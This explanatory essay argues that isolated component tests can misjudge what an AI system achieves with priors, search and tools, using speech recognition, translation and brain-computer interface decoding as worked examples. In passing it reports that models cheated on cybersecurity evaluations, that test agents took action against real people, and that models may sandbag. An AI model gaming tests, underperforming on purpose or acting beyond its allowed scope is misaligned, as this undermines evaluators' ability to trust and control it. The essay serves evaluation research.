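# How tests of isolated skills can miss what an AI system does with a language prior, search and tools

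## What a capability test measures and what it leaves out

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could do something that would enable serious harm. These evaluations usually cover help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks, and AI research that a model carries out largely by itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Evaluators cannot stage such harm, so they give the model smaller tasks, such as answering exam questions or attacking a simulated network, and infer from its score what somebody could do with it in the real world.

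That step is difficult because people seldom use a model the way a test does. They give it a search engine, let it try again, or correct its mistakes themselves. A skill that looks weak alone may be good enough when other parts of the system compensate. Engineers who build speech recognisers, translation programs and devices that turn brain signals into text have worked with this fact for decades. For example, a speech recogniser that gets many individual sounds wrong can still produce a readable transcript if it has a good model of the language. Applying this lesson to safety testing is an argument by analogy, and no published experiment appears to have tested it directly.

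### Who runs the tests and what depends on them

Developers test their own models first. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after several days of internal evaluations of Astra, a then-unreleased model, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It paused the internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in part of the company's training and a hold on its largest planned training run. The company slowed down partly because of the test results and partly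 because models under evaluation had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Anthropic ties scores to decisions more loosely. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff write a Risk Report every three to six months that presents evaluation results and other evidence. The chief executive and a designated officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. The company concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its first policy was stricter on paper. GovAI, a British think tank, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version attached required safeguards to each capability level and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. GovAI adds that such company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European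 Union, so the weaknesses of the tests now matter to regulators too.

Outside organizations also test AI models. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the government's science and technology department, has typically examined new models before their public release. It does so by invitation, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share anything. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. METR, an American nonprofit, builds tests of how well models carry out long tasks without human help and publishes guidance for other evaluators.

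All of these organisations want to know the same thing. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes it as what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish beyond what the actor's existing tools allow. Even with the same model, the answer may be very different for a novice than for a well-equipped laboratory.

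### The transcriber on a bad line

A harmless example helps to fix the terms. Suppose an agency wants to know whether an applicant could transcribe interviews recorded over a crackling telephone line. Her hearing is poor, but she knows the language extremely well. One examiner plays her 100 single words in random order, and she writes down 45 of them correctly. This is a *component test*: a test of one skill in isolation, without the other parts a user could add. A second examiner gives her a complete interview, lets her replay it, supplies a list of the names that occur in it, and marks the finished transcript. Now she gets 92 words in every 100 right. This is an *end-to-end test*, which covers the whole task, done by the whole system. (The figures are invented.)

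Her hearing is no better in the second test. In a random list, "bat" and "pat" are about equally likely, so a crackle over the first consonant leaves her guessing. In a sentence about cricket, she hardly needs the consonant because "bat" is much more likely. Her sense of what a speaker would probably say is a *prior*, the statistical term for a judgement of what is probable before seeing the evidence. Bayes' rule specifies exactly how to combine it with what she hears.

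A *composed system* is a component joined to a prior, a search procedure, a checker or tools. The applicant at her desk is an example. Her hearing is the component, and her knowledge of the language is the prior. When she replays a passage and tries different readings of it, she is searching. The list of names is a tool, and a colleague who sends back sentences that make no sense would be a checker. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, makes a similar distinction between an "AI model", the program that turns inputs into outputs, and an "AI system", which combines one or more models with other components to make something people can use.

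Safety thresholds often apply to a model together with its tools. One of the two routes to OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity is about what a "tool-augmented model" can do, so a test of the model without tools does not measure what the company has to assess. A model's effect also depends on who uses it. CSIS compares the resources needed for a harmful outcome to a ladder. Each actor has already built part of it from expertise, money, equipment or access, so a model that supplies only a few rungs may matter little to a beginner but a lot to someone who lacks only those rungs.

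A *scaffold* is the program around a model that lets it act in steps, use tools and keep track of its work. For the transcriber, it would be an office routine of cutting the recording into short stretches, typing up each one, marking the doubtful words and going back to them at the end. *Elicitation* is an evaluator's effort to get the best performance a model can give, through prompts, tools, a larger budget or fine-tuning (a short course of further training). For the applicant, it would mean clear instructions, decent headphones, enough time and some practice. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques that include encouraging a model to break a task into pieces, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, using scaffolds, and having several copies of a model criticise each other's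 work.

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the measured score and the score that better elicitation would have produced. If the applicant gets 70 words in 100 right on the full interview because her headphones hiss, and would have got 92 with a good pair, the gap is 22 points. An examiner who has only the bad pair sees only the 70. To measure the gap, someone has to do the better elicitation, and even then another examiner with a better idea might raise the score further.

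A component test can have a small elicitation gap and still mislead. With perfect headphones, the applicant might raise her score on the random word list from 45 to 50, and 50 may well be the best her hearing allows. That score would still be a poor predictor of how accurate her transcripts are, because she can't use her knowledge of the language to work out unclear words in a random list.

### Two directions of error

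The first danger is that a test underestimates what a model can do because users will add parts that the test left out. METR (2024) gives practical reasons to expect this. If a developer publishes a model, or someone steals it, other people can train it further. If the model stays on the company's servers but has many users, some of them will find prompts and tools that the evaluators never tried. An evaluator who reports only how the model performs as delivered implicitly assumes that nobody will improve its training, prompts or tools.

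A score can also be too high because the test did part of the task for the model. If the examiner labels the speakers, cuts the recording into clean sentences and types in the difficult names beforehand, the applicant's 92 is partly the examiner's work, and she may do far worse on a raw recording. She could also score well without hearing the recording if it is a famous speech she knows by heart.

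A test that covers only part of a job can overstate how much a model helps with the whole. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. It contrasts this with a trial in which 153 participants did practical laboratory work, and access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they finished a multi-stage task. The written test left out handling materials and recovering from mistakes at the bench. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies measured different outcomes, stronger models have appeared since the trial, and a trial of 153 people could have missed a moderate effect.

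High scores also need checking because the model may have cheated. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models the British institute examined for cheating on cybersecurity tasks had cheated.

Let the setup *s* be everything around the model, including its prompts, tools, time and helpers, and let *p*(*s*) be the model's success rate in that setup. Let *S* be the set of setups that real users could build. A decision about safety requires the maximum of *p*(*s*) over *S*, but a test measures only *p*(*s*₀), the success rate in the setup *s*₀ that the evaluator built. If *s*₀ is in *S*, *p*(*s*₀) cannot exceed the maximum, so apart from sampling error the test cannot overestimate it. If *s*₀ includes help that no user would have, such as answers left in a folder, the score may be too high or too low. The same test can have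 both faults, with a hint in the instructions that raises the score and a missing tool that lowers it.

Evaluators sometimes have good reason not to test the fullest system they can assemble. Component tests are cheap and easy to repeat, and they show which part of the system failed. METR designed its task suite to isolate core abilities such as reasoning and recovering from errors, and to avoid tasks where the result depends heavily on tooling. Realistic tests can also be dangerous. The British AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation, to match the tools an attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents took action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work only after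 tightening its controls. When a test leaves parts of a system out, whoever interprets the score has to account for them.

A model can also score low because it deliberately performs below its ability, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. In that case, the low score comes from the model's behaviour rather than from anything the evaluator left out.

### Failing a test and lacking the ability

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. If the applicant produces an accurate transcript, and nobody slipped her the text, she can do the task under at least some conditions. Even one success in twenty attempts shows this, though it is weak evidence of how reliable she is. If she fails, the examiner learns only that she failed with those headphones, those instructions and that amount of time. The examiner can't conclude that she is unable to do the job, because she might succeed under other conditions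 that an employer could try.

METR's guidelines separate "spurious" failures, which an evaluator could easily fix and which have little to do with underlying ability, from "real" ones with no obvious fix. A failure is spurious if a bug cuts off the end of the task instructions, or if the model submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea counts as real. Sorting failures takes judgement, and METR admits that mistakes can push the final score in either direction. It had not confirmed by experiment that the categories behave as it expected, and it presented the guidelines as informed guesses. A failure classed as real may still be fixable with a scaffold that nobody has thought of yet. METR asks evaluators to declare only that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. It sees no way to be confident that none exists,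 since another team might try 100 strategies and find one that works within a week.

A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when a capable model would have been unlikely to fail it. If the instructions were cut off, everyone fails, so the result is no evidence about ability. If the applicant had good equipment, a week to practise and an examiner who fixed every problem she reported, a bad transcript is strong evidence that she lacks the skill. It is weaker evidence if the examiner had only one afternoon, which is why the time that outside testers get with a model matters so much. Song and colleagues judged in 2025 that tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. OpenAI's wording about Astra the following year fits that judgement. The company acted without proof that the model had the capability, because it could not rule it out.

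Published research often omits the details a reader needs to tell whether a model lacks an ability or only failed to show it on the test. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They argue that a claim about capability without an account of how it was elicited is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". They estimate that about half of the abstracts nevertheless draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering, but only 21.2% of the full-text articles on such models disclose whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the tests, so they cannot tell how many reported failures would become successes under a better setup.

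## How a decoder combines weak evidence with a language prior

The transcriber in the earlier example made up for poor hearing with her knowledge of the language. Speech recognisers and translation programs do something similar with probabilities. A *channel model* gives the probability of the noisy signal for each message that could have produced it. The prior is usually a language model, which gives the probability of each message. A *decoder* searches for the message that best fits both. Engineers have published scores for the separate parts and for the whole system, so we can see how much these scores can differ and what the difference depends on.

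### The noisy-channel rule

Let *x* be the message that somebody sent and *y* the signal that arrived. In speech recognition, *x* is a sentence and *y* is the recorded sound. The decoder should pick the message with the highest probability given the signal, *P*(*x*|*y*). Bayes' rule rewrites that probability as

*P*(*x*|*y*) = *P*(*y*|*x*) *P*(*x*) / *P*(*y*).

The denominator, *P*(*y*), is the same for every candidate message, so it has no effect on which one wins. Dropping it leaves the noisy-channel rule:

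*x̂* = arg max *P*(*y*|*x*) *P*(*x*),

where "arg max" means the *x* that makes the product largest. The first factor is the channel model and the second is the prior. Lafferty and Suhm, in *Cluster Expansions and Iterative Scaling for Maximum Entropy Language Models*, set out the rule in this form for both speech recognition and translation.

The decoder uses a model of how messages turn into signals, although its task is to recover messages from signals. Chen (1996), in *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, gave the practical reason that nobody at the time knew how to build an accurate model of *P*(*x*|*y*) for speech directly. Splitting the problem also lets engineers train the channel model on pairs of signals and messages and the prior on text alone. Yu (2017) points out in *Tackling Sequence to Sequence Mapping Problems with Neural Networks* that transcribed speech and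 Swahili-English translations are scarce, while English text is abundant.

Chen's example shows how the channel model and the prior work together. The sounds of "he is too forbearing" fit "he is two four baring" equally well, so the channel model cannot separate them. The prior favors the first sentence because hardly anyone would say the second. "He is very forbearing" is about as common as the first sentence, but the channel model rules it out because it doesn't match the sounds.

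The rule goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, which dealt with recovering messages sent over noisy lines. Warren Weaver then suggested treating translation the same way. As Yu describes Weaver's view, a foreign speaker intends an English sentence, and a noisy channel turns it into a foreign one. Researchers dropped the idea because they lacked the computing power and had theoretical objections. Lalit Bahl, Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer described the statistical approach to continuous speech in 1983, and in 1990 Peter Brown and his colleagues brought it back to translation. Chen lists other uses, including handwriting recognition and spelling correction, where the noisy channel is a careless typist.

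### A reader that gets most words wrong

Suppose a machine reads printed words one letter at a time and gets each letter right with probability 0.7. When it makes a mistake, it is equally likely to report any of the other 25 letters, so each particular wrong letter has probability 0.3/25 = 0.012. (These figures and the ones for context below are invented.)

The machine reads a five-letter word perfectly with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%. A component test that accepted only perfect words would fail it 83 times in 100. However, the probability of at most two wrong letters is

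0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴ + 10 × 0.3² × 0.7³ = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837,

or 84%. Most of its failures are therefore near misses, and a near miss narrows the possibilities a great deal. There are about 11.9 million strings of five letters, and only 6,376 of them differ from a given reading in two places or fewer. If English had 5,000 five-letter words scattered at random among those strings, fewer than three would fall that close to a typical reading by chance. Real words cluster more than that, so the list of candidates is often longer, but it is still short enough for context to settle many cases.

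Now suppose the machine outputs "hopse". No such word exists. "House" and "horse" each differ from it in one letter, so the channel model gives them the same probability:

*P*("hopse"|"house") = *P*("hopse"|"horse") = 0.7⁴ × 0.012 = 0.0029.

The letters fit "house" and "horse" equally well, so the choice depends on the prior. ("Copse" fits equally well too, but we assume it is too rare in this context to matter.) After "From the road they could see the", the language model makes "house" 100 times as probable as "horse". The decoder therefore outputs "house", which is right with probability 100/101, or about 99%, if the word is one of those two.

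If the word on the page was "horse", the same calculation gives the wrong answer. The machine still outputs "hopse", the letters still match "horse" and "house" equally well, and the decoder still picks "house". A reader can't detect the error from the output, because it is the same in both cases and "house" makes a good sentence.

Even when the machine reads a word correctly, the decoder can output a different one. Reading an "r" in the third place is 0.7/0.012 = 58 times as probable if the word is "horse" as if it is "house". But the prior favours "house" by 100 to 1, so "house" remains more probable, by 100 to 58. In this context the decoder can never output "horse" from a single reading. A second, independent reading would help, because two readings of "r" would favour "horse" by about 3,400 to 1, which outweighs the prior.

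If "house" occurs 100 times as often in such sentences, always picking it is consistent with Bayes' rule and gives the fewest errors overall. But all the errors fall on the unexpected word. The composed system would be right about 99% of the time on ordinary text and would fail every time on a test of sentences about horses. Its score therefore depends partly on how predictable the test material is.

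### Weights and length

Multiplying hundreds of small probabilities soon produces numbers too small for a computer to store, so decoders add logarithms instead. They also let an engineer adjust the balance between the parts:

score(*x*) = log *P*(*y*|*x*) + *λ* log *P*(*x*) + *β*|*x*|.

Here |*x*| is the length of the message, and the engineer tunes *λ* and *β* on examples kept out of training. With *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0, this is the noisy-channel rule. With *λ* = 0 the prior has no influence, and with *λ* = 2 prior odds of 100 to 1 become 10,000 to 1. In the example above, a correctly read "horse" would score higher than "house" for any *λ* below 0.88.

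The prior may need a weight other than 1 because the two models are not exact. For instance, a recogniser that treats neighbouring slices of sound as independent counts nearly the same evidence several times and becomes too confident, which a larger weight on the prior can correct. Without the length term, the decoder would tend to produce texts that are too short, because each extra word multiplies the prior by a number below 1.

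Many modern recognisers are neural networks that estimate *P*(*x*|*y*) directly. Engineers often add a language model to these too, using the score log *P*(*x*|*y*) + *λ* log *P*(*x*). *Merging the Knowledge of LLMs for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes this method, called shallow fusion, as widely adopted. The score doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, because a network trained on transcripts has already learned some of the prior, and adding log *P*(*x*) counts that part twice. The method is justified by its results on held-out recordings once *λ* has been tuned.

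### Searching for the best message

The rule defines which message is best but doesn't provide a way to find it. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word sentences, far too many to score one by one. *Beam search* builds the message from left to right. The decoder extends each partial message with possible next words, scores the results and keeps only the best *k*, where *k* is the beam width. It repeats this until the messages are complete.

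The beam width matters because later words can change which earlier word is most probable. Suppose the sentence about the view from the road continues with "gallop". A decoder with a beam width of 1 has already discarded "horse" and must keep "house". A decoder with a width of 2 still has "horse" as a candidate. If "gallop" is 10,000 times as probable after "the horse" as after "the house", it turns odds of 100 to 1 against "horse" into odds of 100 to 1 in its favour. The two decoders use the same letters and the same language model, and differ only in how much they search.

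In *LLMs and Speech*, Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a recogniser joined to a separate language model. Widening the beam from 1 to 32 lowered the *word error rate* from 6.40% to 5.83%. This rate is the number of substituted, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text. But when a large language model took in the audio and did the decoding by itself, wider beams usually made the transcripts worse. In one setup with a width of 32, the model sometimes added more than 500 words to a single utterance. A wider search finds messages with higher scores, which helps only if those messages also tend to be more accurate.

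*Reranking* is a way to use a prior with less computation. The recogniser produces a list of complete candidate transcripts, and the language model helps to choose among them. This works only if the list contains something better than the recogniser's first choice, and Novosad (2026), in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, checked how often it does. The recogniser he studied had an error rate of 6.02% on the harder development recordings of LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read audiobooks. When he drew 16 candidates for each utterance and used the correct transcript to pick the best one, the rate fell to 4.44%. With 128 candidates it fell to 3.53%. The recogniser was already producing many of the better transcripts but ranking them too low.

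Novosad tried to find those better transcripts without looking at the answers. Eleven methods that used only the recogniser's scores and its representation of the sound gave no statistically significant improvement. He then added RoBERTa, a language model trained on text, to weight each candidate by its plausibility as text. His method uses these weights to pick the candidate with the fewest expected character errors, measured against the other candidates. On separate test recordings, the error rate fell from 5.96% to 5.42%. This gain is modest compared with perfect selection, which would have cut the error rate by 2.5 points on the development set.

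The same method gave significant improvements in 11 of 13 conditions. One of the two exceptions was speeches from the European Parliament, where the first choice was already the best available for 91.5% of utterances. In the other, the background noise was as loud as the speech. The candidates there were too poor for better selection to help, because a language prior can only help choose among the readings that the signal supports and can't restore information that the recogniser has lost.

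### The prior helps weak recognisers most

*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest measurements of a component with and without a language prior. Its largest recogniser first learned from 53,200 hours of untranscribed audiobook recordings by picking out the correct representation of a hidden stretch of sound from a set of wrong ones. The researchers then trained it to output letters, using different amounts of transcribed speech, from ten minutes (48 short recordings) to 960 hours.

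They tested each version with no language model, with a 4-gram model, and with a Transformer. A 4-gram model predicts each word from the three words before it, using counts from a large body of text. A Transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, can use much more of the preceding text. The table gives word error rates in percent on LibriSpeech's cleaner test recordings. The last column gives *λ*, the tuned weight on the 4-gram model.

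| Transcribed speech | No language model | 4-gram | Transformer | 4-gram weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40.2 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.86 |
| 1 hour | 17.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.09 |
| 10 hours | 6.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.12 |
| 100 hours | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.15 |
| 960 hours | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.57 |

The Transformer language model helped most when the recogniser performed worst on its own. It removed 88% of the errors when the recogniser was given ten minutes of transcribed speech, and 18% when it was given 960 hours. Without a language model, the ten-minute recogniser made 18 times as many errors as the 960-hour one, but with the Transformer it made fewer than three times as many. Its error rate with the Transformer was 4.8%, lower than the 6.3% of the ten-hour recogniser without a language model.

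The tuned weight on the 4-gram model shows the same pattern. It fell from 3.86 to 1.57 as the recogniser improved, with a tiny rise between ten and 100 hours, so the best setting for a good recogniser is wrong for a weak one. In the "house" example, a weight of 3.86 would turn odds of 100 to 1 into about 50 million to 1, while a weight of 1.57 would give about 1,400 to 1. These weights depend on the scale of the recogniser's own scores, so they don't measure how much of a transcript came from the prior.

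A system that gets 40% of words wrong can still be close to a good transcript, partly because the test counts a word with one wrong letter as a complete failure. If letter errors were independent, a recogniser that got 90% of letters right would still get 41% of five-letter words wrong, since 0.9⁵ is 0.59. A recogniser with a 40% word error rate on its own can therefore still provide a lot of correct information about the letters, which the language model uses.

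The improvement comes from the language prior, the search and the tuning together. Baevski and colleagues tuned the weights over 128 trials, and in the final tests they kept up to 1,500 partial transcripts in the beam with the 4-gram model and 500 with the Transformer. Their prior also suited the task well, because the language models were trained on text collected for the same audiobook corpus.

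An evaluator who saw only the ten-minute recogniser's scores without a language model would wrongly conclude that it was useless for transcription. Evaluators could make the same mistake in a dangerous-capability evaluation if a model narrowly fails a component test, on a task where users have good background knowledge and can try many candidates. They would not be making that mistake with a model whose answers carry no information about the right one. Both models would get the same result on a pass/fail test, so evaluators would learn more by also recording how close each failure was.

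### Translation and the value of a poor component

Translation shows how the parts depend on each other. Modern systems usually have a direct model, which translates a German sentence into English, for example. A noisy-channel system adds a language model for English and a channel model that works backwards, scoring how probable the original German would be given the proposed English. The channel model guards against a known failure in which the output is fluent but omits part of the source or has little to do with it. Yu gives a Chinese example in which the direct model dropped the word "investigation" and the noisy-channel system kept it.

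Scoring every possible English word with the backward model would be very slow. *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation* (Yee, Ng and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses the direct model to propose candidates. With a beam width of 5, the direct model proposes ten next words for each partial translation. The other two models help score the resulting 50 candidates, and the decoder keeps the best five. The paper also tests reranking, in which the direct model generates 50 complete translations and all three models score them.

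Translation quality was measured in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation overlaps with a human one. In the German-to-English reranking test, the direct model alone scored 34.5. Adding the channel model raised this to 35.1, and adding the language model instead raised it to 36.0. Adding both raised it to 37.7, a gain of 3.2 points, which is more than the sum of the separate gains of 0.6 and 1.5. A language model helps more when another model checks its choices against the source. On the three other translation tasks, adding both raised the score by between 1.2 and 2.2 points.

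Some of the 3.2 points would have come from any extra model. Two direct models together scored 35.5. The best competing system, which included a language model and a second translator that worked from right to left, scored 36.8, or 0.9 points less than the noisy-channel system. When the decoder used all three models during the search, the gain over the direct model was 1.9 points, but it fell to 0.8 when Yee and colleagues stopped adjusting the scores for sentence length.

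Bhosale, Yee and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models not just for Pre-training*, then tested how good the backward model had to be by training versions of very different sizes. Translating on its own, the largest scored 38.0 BLEU and the smallest scored 10.0, too poor to be of much use. The full German-to-English system scored 40.3 with the largest backward model and 40.2 with the smallest. Without any backward model, the direct model and the language model together scored 39.7.

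A difference of 28 points in the component test shrank to 0.1 in the end-to-end test. The component test measured how well the backward model writes German translations, a skill the composed system hardly needed. In that system, the backward model only has to give low scores to English sentences that don't match the German, which is much easier. With wider beams, the larger backward models did outperform the smaller ones, because they had more candidates to tell apart.

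The direct model scored 38.8 alone and proposed every candidate, so the small model should not be credited with the 40.2 points. In Yu's experiments, on a task that required the correct inflected forms of German nouns, the direct model was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 78.1% when only a channel model and a language model scored its proposals, and rose to 90.9% when all three did.

### When the prior makes things worse

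*Automated speech tools for helping communities process restricted-access corpora for language revival* (San, Bartelds and colleagues, 2022) reports a case where a language model did harm. In the early 1970s, Jimmie Barker, the last first-language speaker of Muruwari, an Aboriginal language of New South Wales, recorded 136 hours of Muruwari words with English commentary. The researchers wanted to transcribe the English automatically so that the tapes' custodian could see what each one contained before deciding who could listen to it.

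San and colleagues started from a version of wav2vec 2.0 that other researchers had already trained on American telephone calls. It had a mean word error rate of 35.6% on Barker's Australian English. Further training on 39 seconds of his speech lowered this to 18.2%. They then added a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. They had built it from 8,359 English sentences in a dictionary of Warlpiri, another Australian language, hoping it would help with words such as "spear" and "kangaroo". With the bigram model, the mean error rate over ten random divisions of the data rose to 20.0%.

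Part of the explanation may be that the prior didn't suit the material. It was built from only about 75,000 words of tidy dictionary examples, whereas the transcripts recorded a man thinking aloud, false starts included. This mismatch can't fully explain the result, because in an earlier experiment the same bigram model lowered the error rate from 19.5% to 14% for a recogniser trained on 39 minutes of Barker's speech. San and colleagues suspect that the weighting needs more care when there is so little training speech. The two experiments also differed in how they set up the recogniser's output letters, so the cause remains open.

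Without the bigram model, the two recognisers had almost the same error rate, 18.2% and 19.5%, but adding it raised one recogniser's error rate and lowered the other's. A component's score without a prior therefore isn't enough to predict how much the prior will help, although the wav2vec 2.0 table might suggest that it is. The benefit also depends on how well the prior matches the material, how much weight it is given, and what kind of errors the component makes.

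San and colleagues also timed four people as they corrected transcripts, which measures usefulness more directly than an error rate does. Typing the English in a half-hour recording from scratch took 91.5 minutes on average. Correcting the output of the original recogniser, which had an error rate of about 36%, took 63 minutes. Correction took 55.5 minutes with the 39-minute recogniser and 59.5 minutes when the bigram model was added, although the transcripts then had fewer errors. With so few people and recordings, the last three times are too close to rank. Still, the large improvement in error rate saved little further time.

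The same problem arises in a newer form when engineers ask a large language model to correct a finished transcript. The model works from the text and has no direct access to the sound. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) sorts the resulting errors into types, which include changing the content, continuing the text beyond its end and correcting the speaker's grammar. If the speaker really did say something ungrammatical, "correcting" it is the same mistake as changing "horse" to "house".

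### How current recognisers include a language model

Engineers can add a language model's score during the search, use the model to rerank finished candidates, or ask it to rewrite a transcript. According to Schmitt and colleagues, the most common way to use a large language model is to train it to accept sound as well as text. An encoder turns the audio into a series of numerical vectors. The language model receives these as if they were the beginning of a document and continues with the transcript. In this design, the prior and the decoder are parts of the same network.

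This design is common among the best systems. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng et al., 2025) compares 86 recognisers on the same recordings. As of March 2026, six of the ten most accurate on short English recordings used a large language model as the decoder, and two others did not disclose their design. The top system, with an average error rate of 5.42%, used a similar decoder that had not first been trained on large amounts of text. The best recogniser with the simple output layer that Novosad studied, which predicts each slice of sound separately, ranked 34th at 7.40%, but it ran about five times as fast as the top system. These systems also differ in size and training data, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the language model.

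Schmitt and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, training on 25,000 hours of transcribed speech and using the same language models in both designs. On test recordings similar to the training speech, the older method of adding a separate language model's score did slightly better than the built-in design, with an error rate of 5.73% against 6.13% for their largest models. On more varied recordings, with a smaller language model, the built-in design did better, at 10.29% against 11.06%. They don't know why the order changed.

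They also trained a conventional recogniser using no text except the transcripts. Its error rate was 5.93%, about the same as the 5.94% of a recogniser built around a small pre-trained language model. This fits the bottom rows of the wav2vec 2.0 table, where a recogniser trained on plenty of transcribed speech gains little from an outside prior.

A built-in prior makes the recogniser harder to test separately. With shallow fusion, an engineer can set *λ* to zero and measure the recogniser alone, but there is no such setting when the language model itself writes the transcript. Schmitt and colleagues could still do the reverse test by running the language model without the audio, as an ordinary text predictor. Researchers who decode text from brain signals need a control of this kind, because a fluent sentence may contain very little information from those signals.

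## Brain-to-text decoding and the test for guessing

Some people who can no longer speak intelligibly still produce speech-related brain activity when they try to talk. A speech brain-computer interface records this activity through electrodes and turns it into text, much as a speech recogniser does with sound from a microphone. Researchers often publish separate scores for how well the device reads the signal and for the finished sentences, so readers can see how much the two differ. Some have also tested what a language model produces when the signal is empty.

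### From electrodes to sentences

The participant in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) was a woman who had lost intelligible speech to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerve cells that control movement. She had four small electrode arrays in her brain, but all the data for decoding came from the two in an area that controls speech movements.

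The device measures the electrical activity of neurons near each electrode in short slices of time. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses these measurements to estimate the probability of each *phoneme*, a sound that distinguishes one word from another, such as the "b" in "bat". It also gives probabilities for a silence between words and for a "blank", meaning that no new sound has begun. A decoder combines the phoneme probabilities with a language model and searches for the most probable sentence, as in the noisy-channel rule. Words appeared on a screen while the woman was still trying to speak, and she pressed a button when she had finished.

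The *phoneme error rate* is the equivalent of the word error rate for phonemes. It is a component test because it measures the network before the language model has any influence, while the word error rate of the finished sentence is an end-to-end test.

The phoneme error rate counts only the network's first choice, although the decoder uses all the probabilities. To take invented numbers, suppose the woman tried to say "b" and the network gave "p" a probability of 0.5 and "b" 0.45. That counts as one error, and so would 0.99 for "p" and 0.001 for "b". The language model can correct the first error if it rates "b" slightly more than 1.1 times as likely as "p", but to correct the second it would have to rate "b" more than 990 times as likely. Willett and colleagues found that their network mostly confused phonemes that the mouth forms in similar ways, so many of its errors were near misses.

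### Similar phoneme errors, different word errors

Willett and colleagues tested the system with a 50-word vocabulary, enough for some simple everyday sentences, and a 125,000-word vocabulary, which covers general English. The woman either vocalised or silently mouthed the words. The last two rows of the table come from later analyses of the same recordings. All figures are percentages.

| Condition | Phoneme error rate | Word error rate |
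|---|---|---|
| 50 words, vocalised | 21.4 | 9.1 |
| 50 words, mouthed | 22.1 | 11.2 |
| 125,000 words, vocalised | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| 125,000 words, mouthed | 20.9 | 24.7 |
| 125,000 words, vocalised, better language model | 19.7 | 17.4 |
| The same, with training sentences recorded closer in time to the test | 17.0 | 11.8 |

The network decoded phonemes slightly less accurately in the 50-word test than in the 125,000-word test, yet the finished sentences had fewer than half as many errors. Choosing among 50 equally likely words takes 5.6 bits, while choosing among 125,000 takes about 17. A signal with one phoneme in five wrong is often good enough to choose among 50 words. If phoneme errors were independent, about 60% of four-phoneme words would contain at least one error in either test, so the language model repaired many words in both.

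The two tests used different sentences, which could have explained part of the gap, so Willett and colleagues decoded the network's outputs from the 50-word test again with larger and larger vocabularies. The advantage remained only with vocabularies of about 50 to 100 words, and the error rate had stopped rising by about 1,000 words. A system built by Sean Metzger and colleagues fits this pattern, though it used a different participant and electrodes on the surface of the brain. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) gives the system's phoneme error rate as 18.5% and its word error rate as 25.5%, with a vocabulary of 1,024 words.

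The better language model removed 27% of the word errors without any change to the network or the recordings. Part of the original 23.8% word error rate therefore came from a weak language prior, not from the limits of the electrodes. The signal also mattered, since using training sentences from closer in time to the test lowered the phoneme error rate by 2.7 points and the word error rate by another 5.6 points.

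Willett and colleagues concluded that good decoding did not rely too heavily on the language model. The phoneme error rate supports this, since random guessing among 39 phonemes would be wrong about 97% of the time. But the word error rate depended heavily on the vocabulary and the language model, so it could not have been predicted from the phoneme error rate alone.

### A device for daily conversation

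*An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes the next system, which made far fewer errors. The participant was a man in his forties who also had ALS. His device had 256 electrodes, all in speech-related areas of the brain. The system used three language models in turn, one to assemble phonemes into words and two to find the most likely English sentence.

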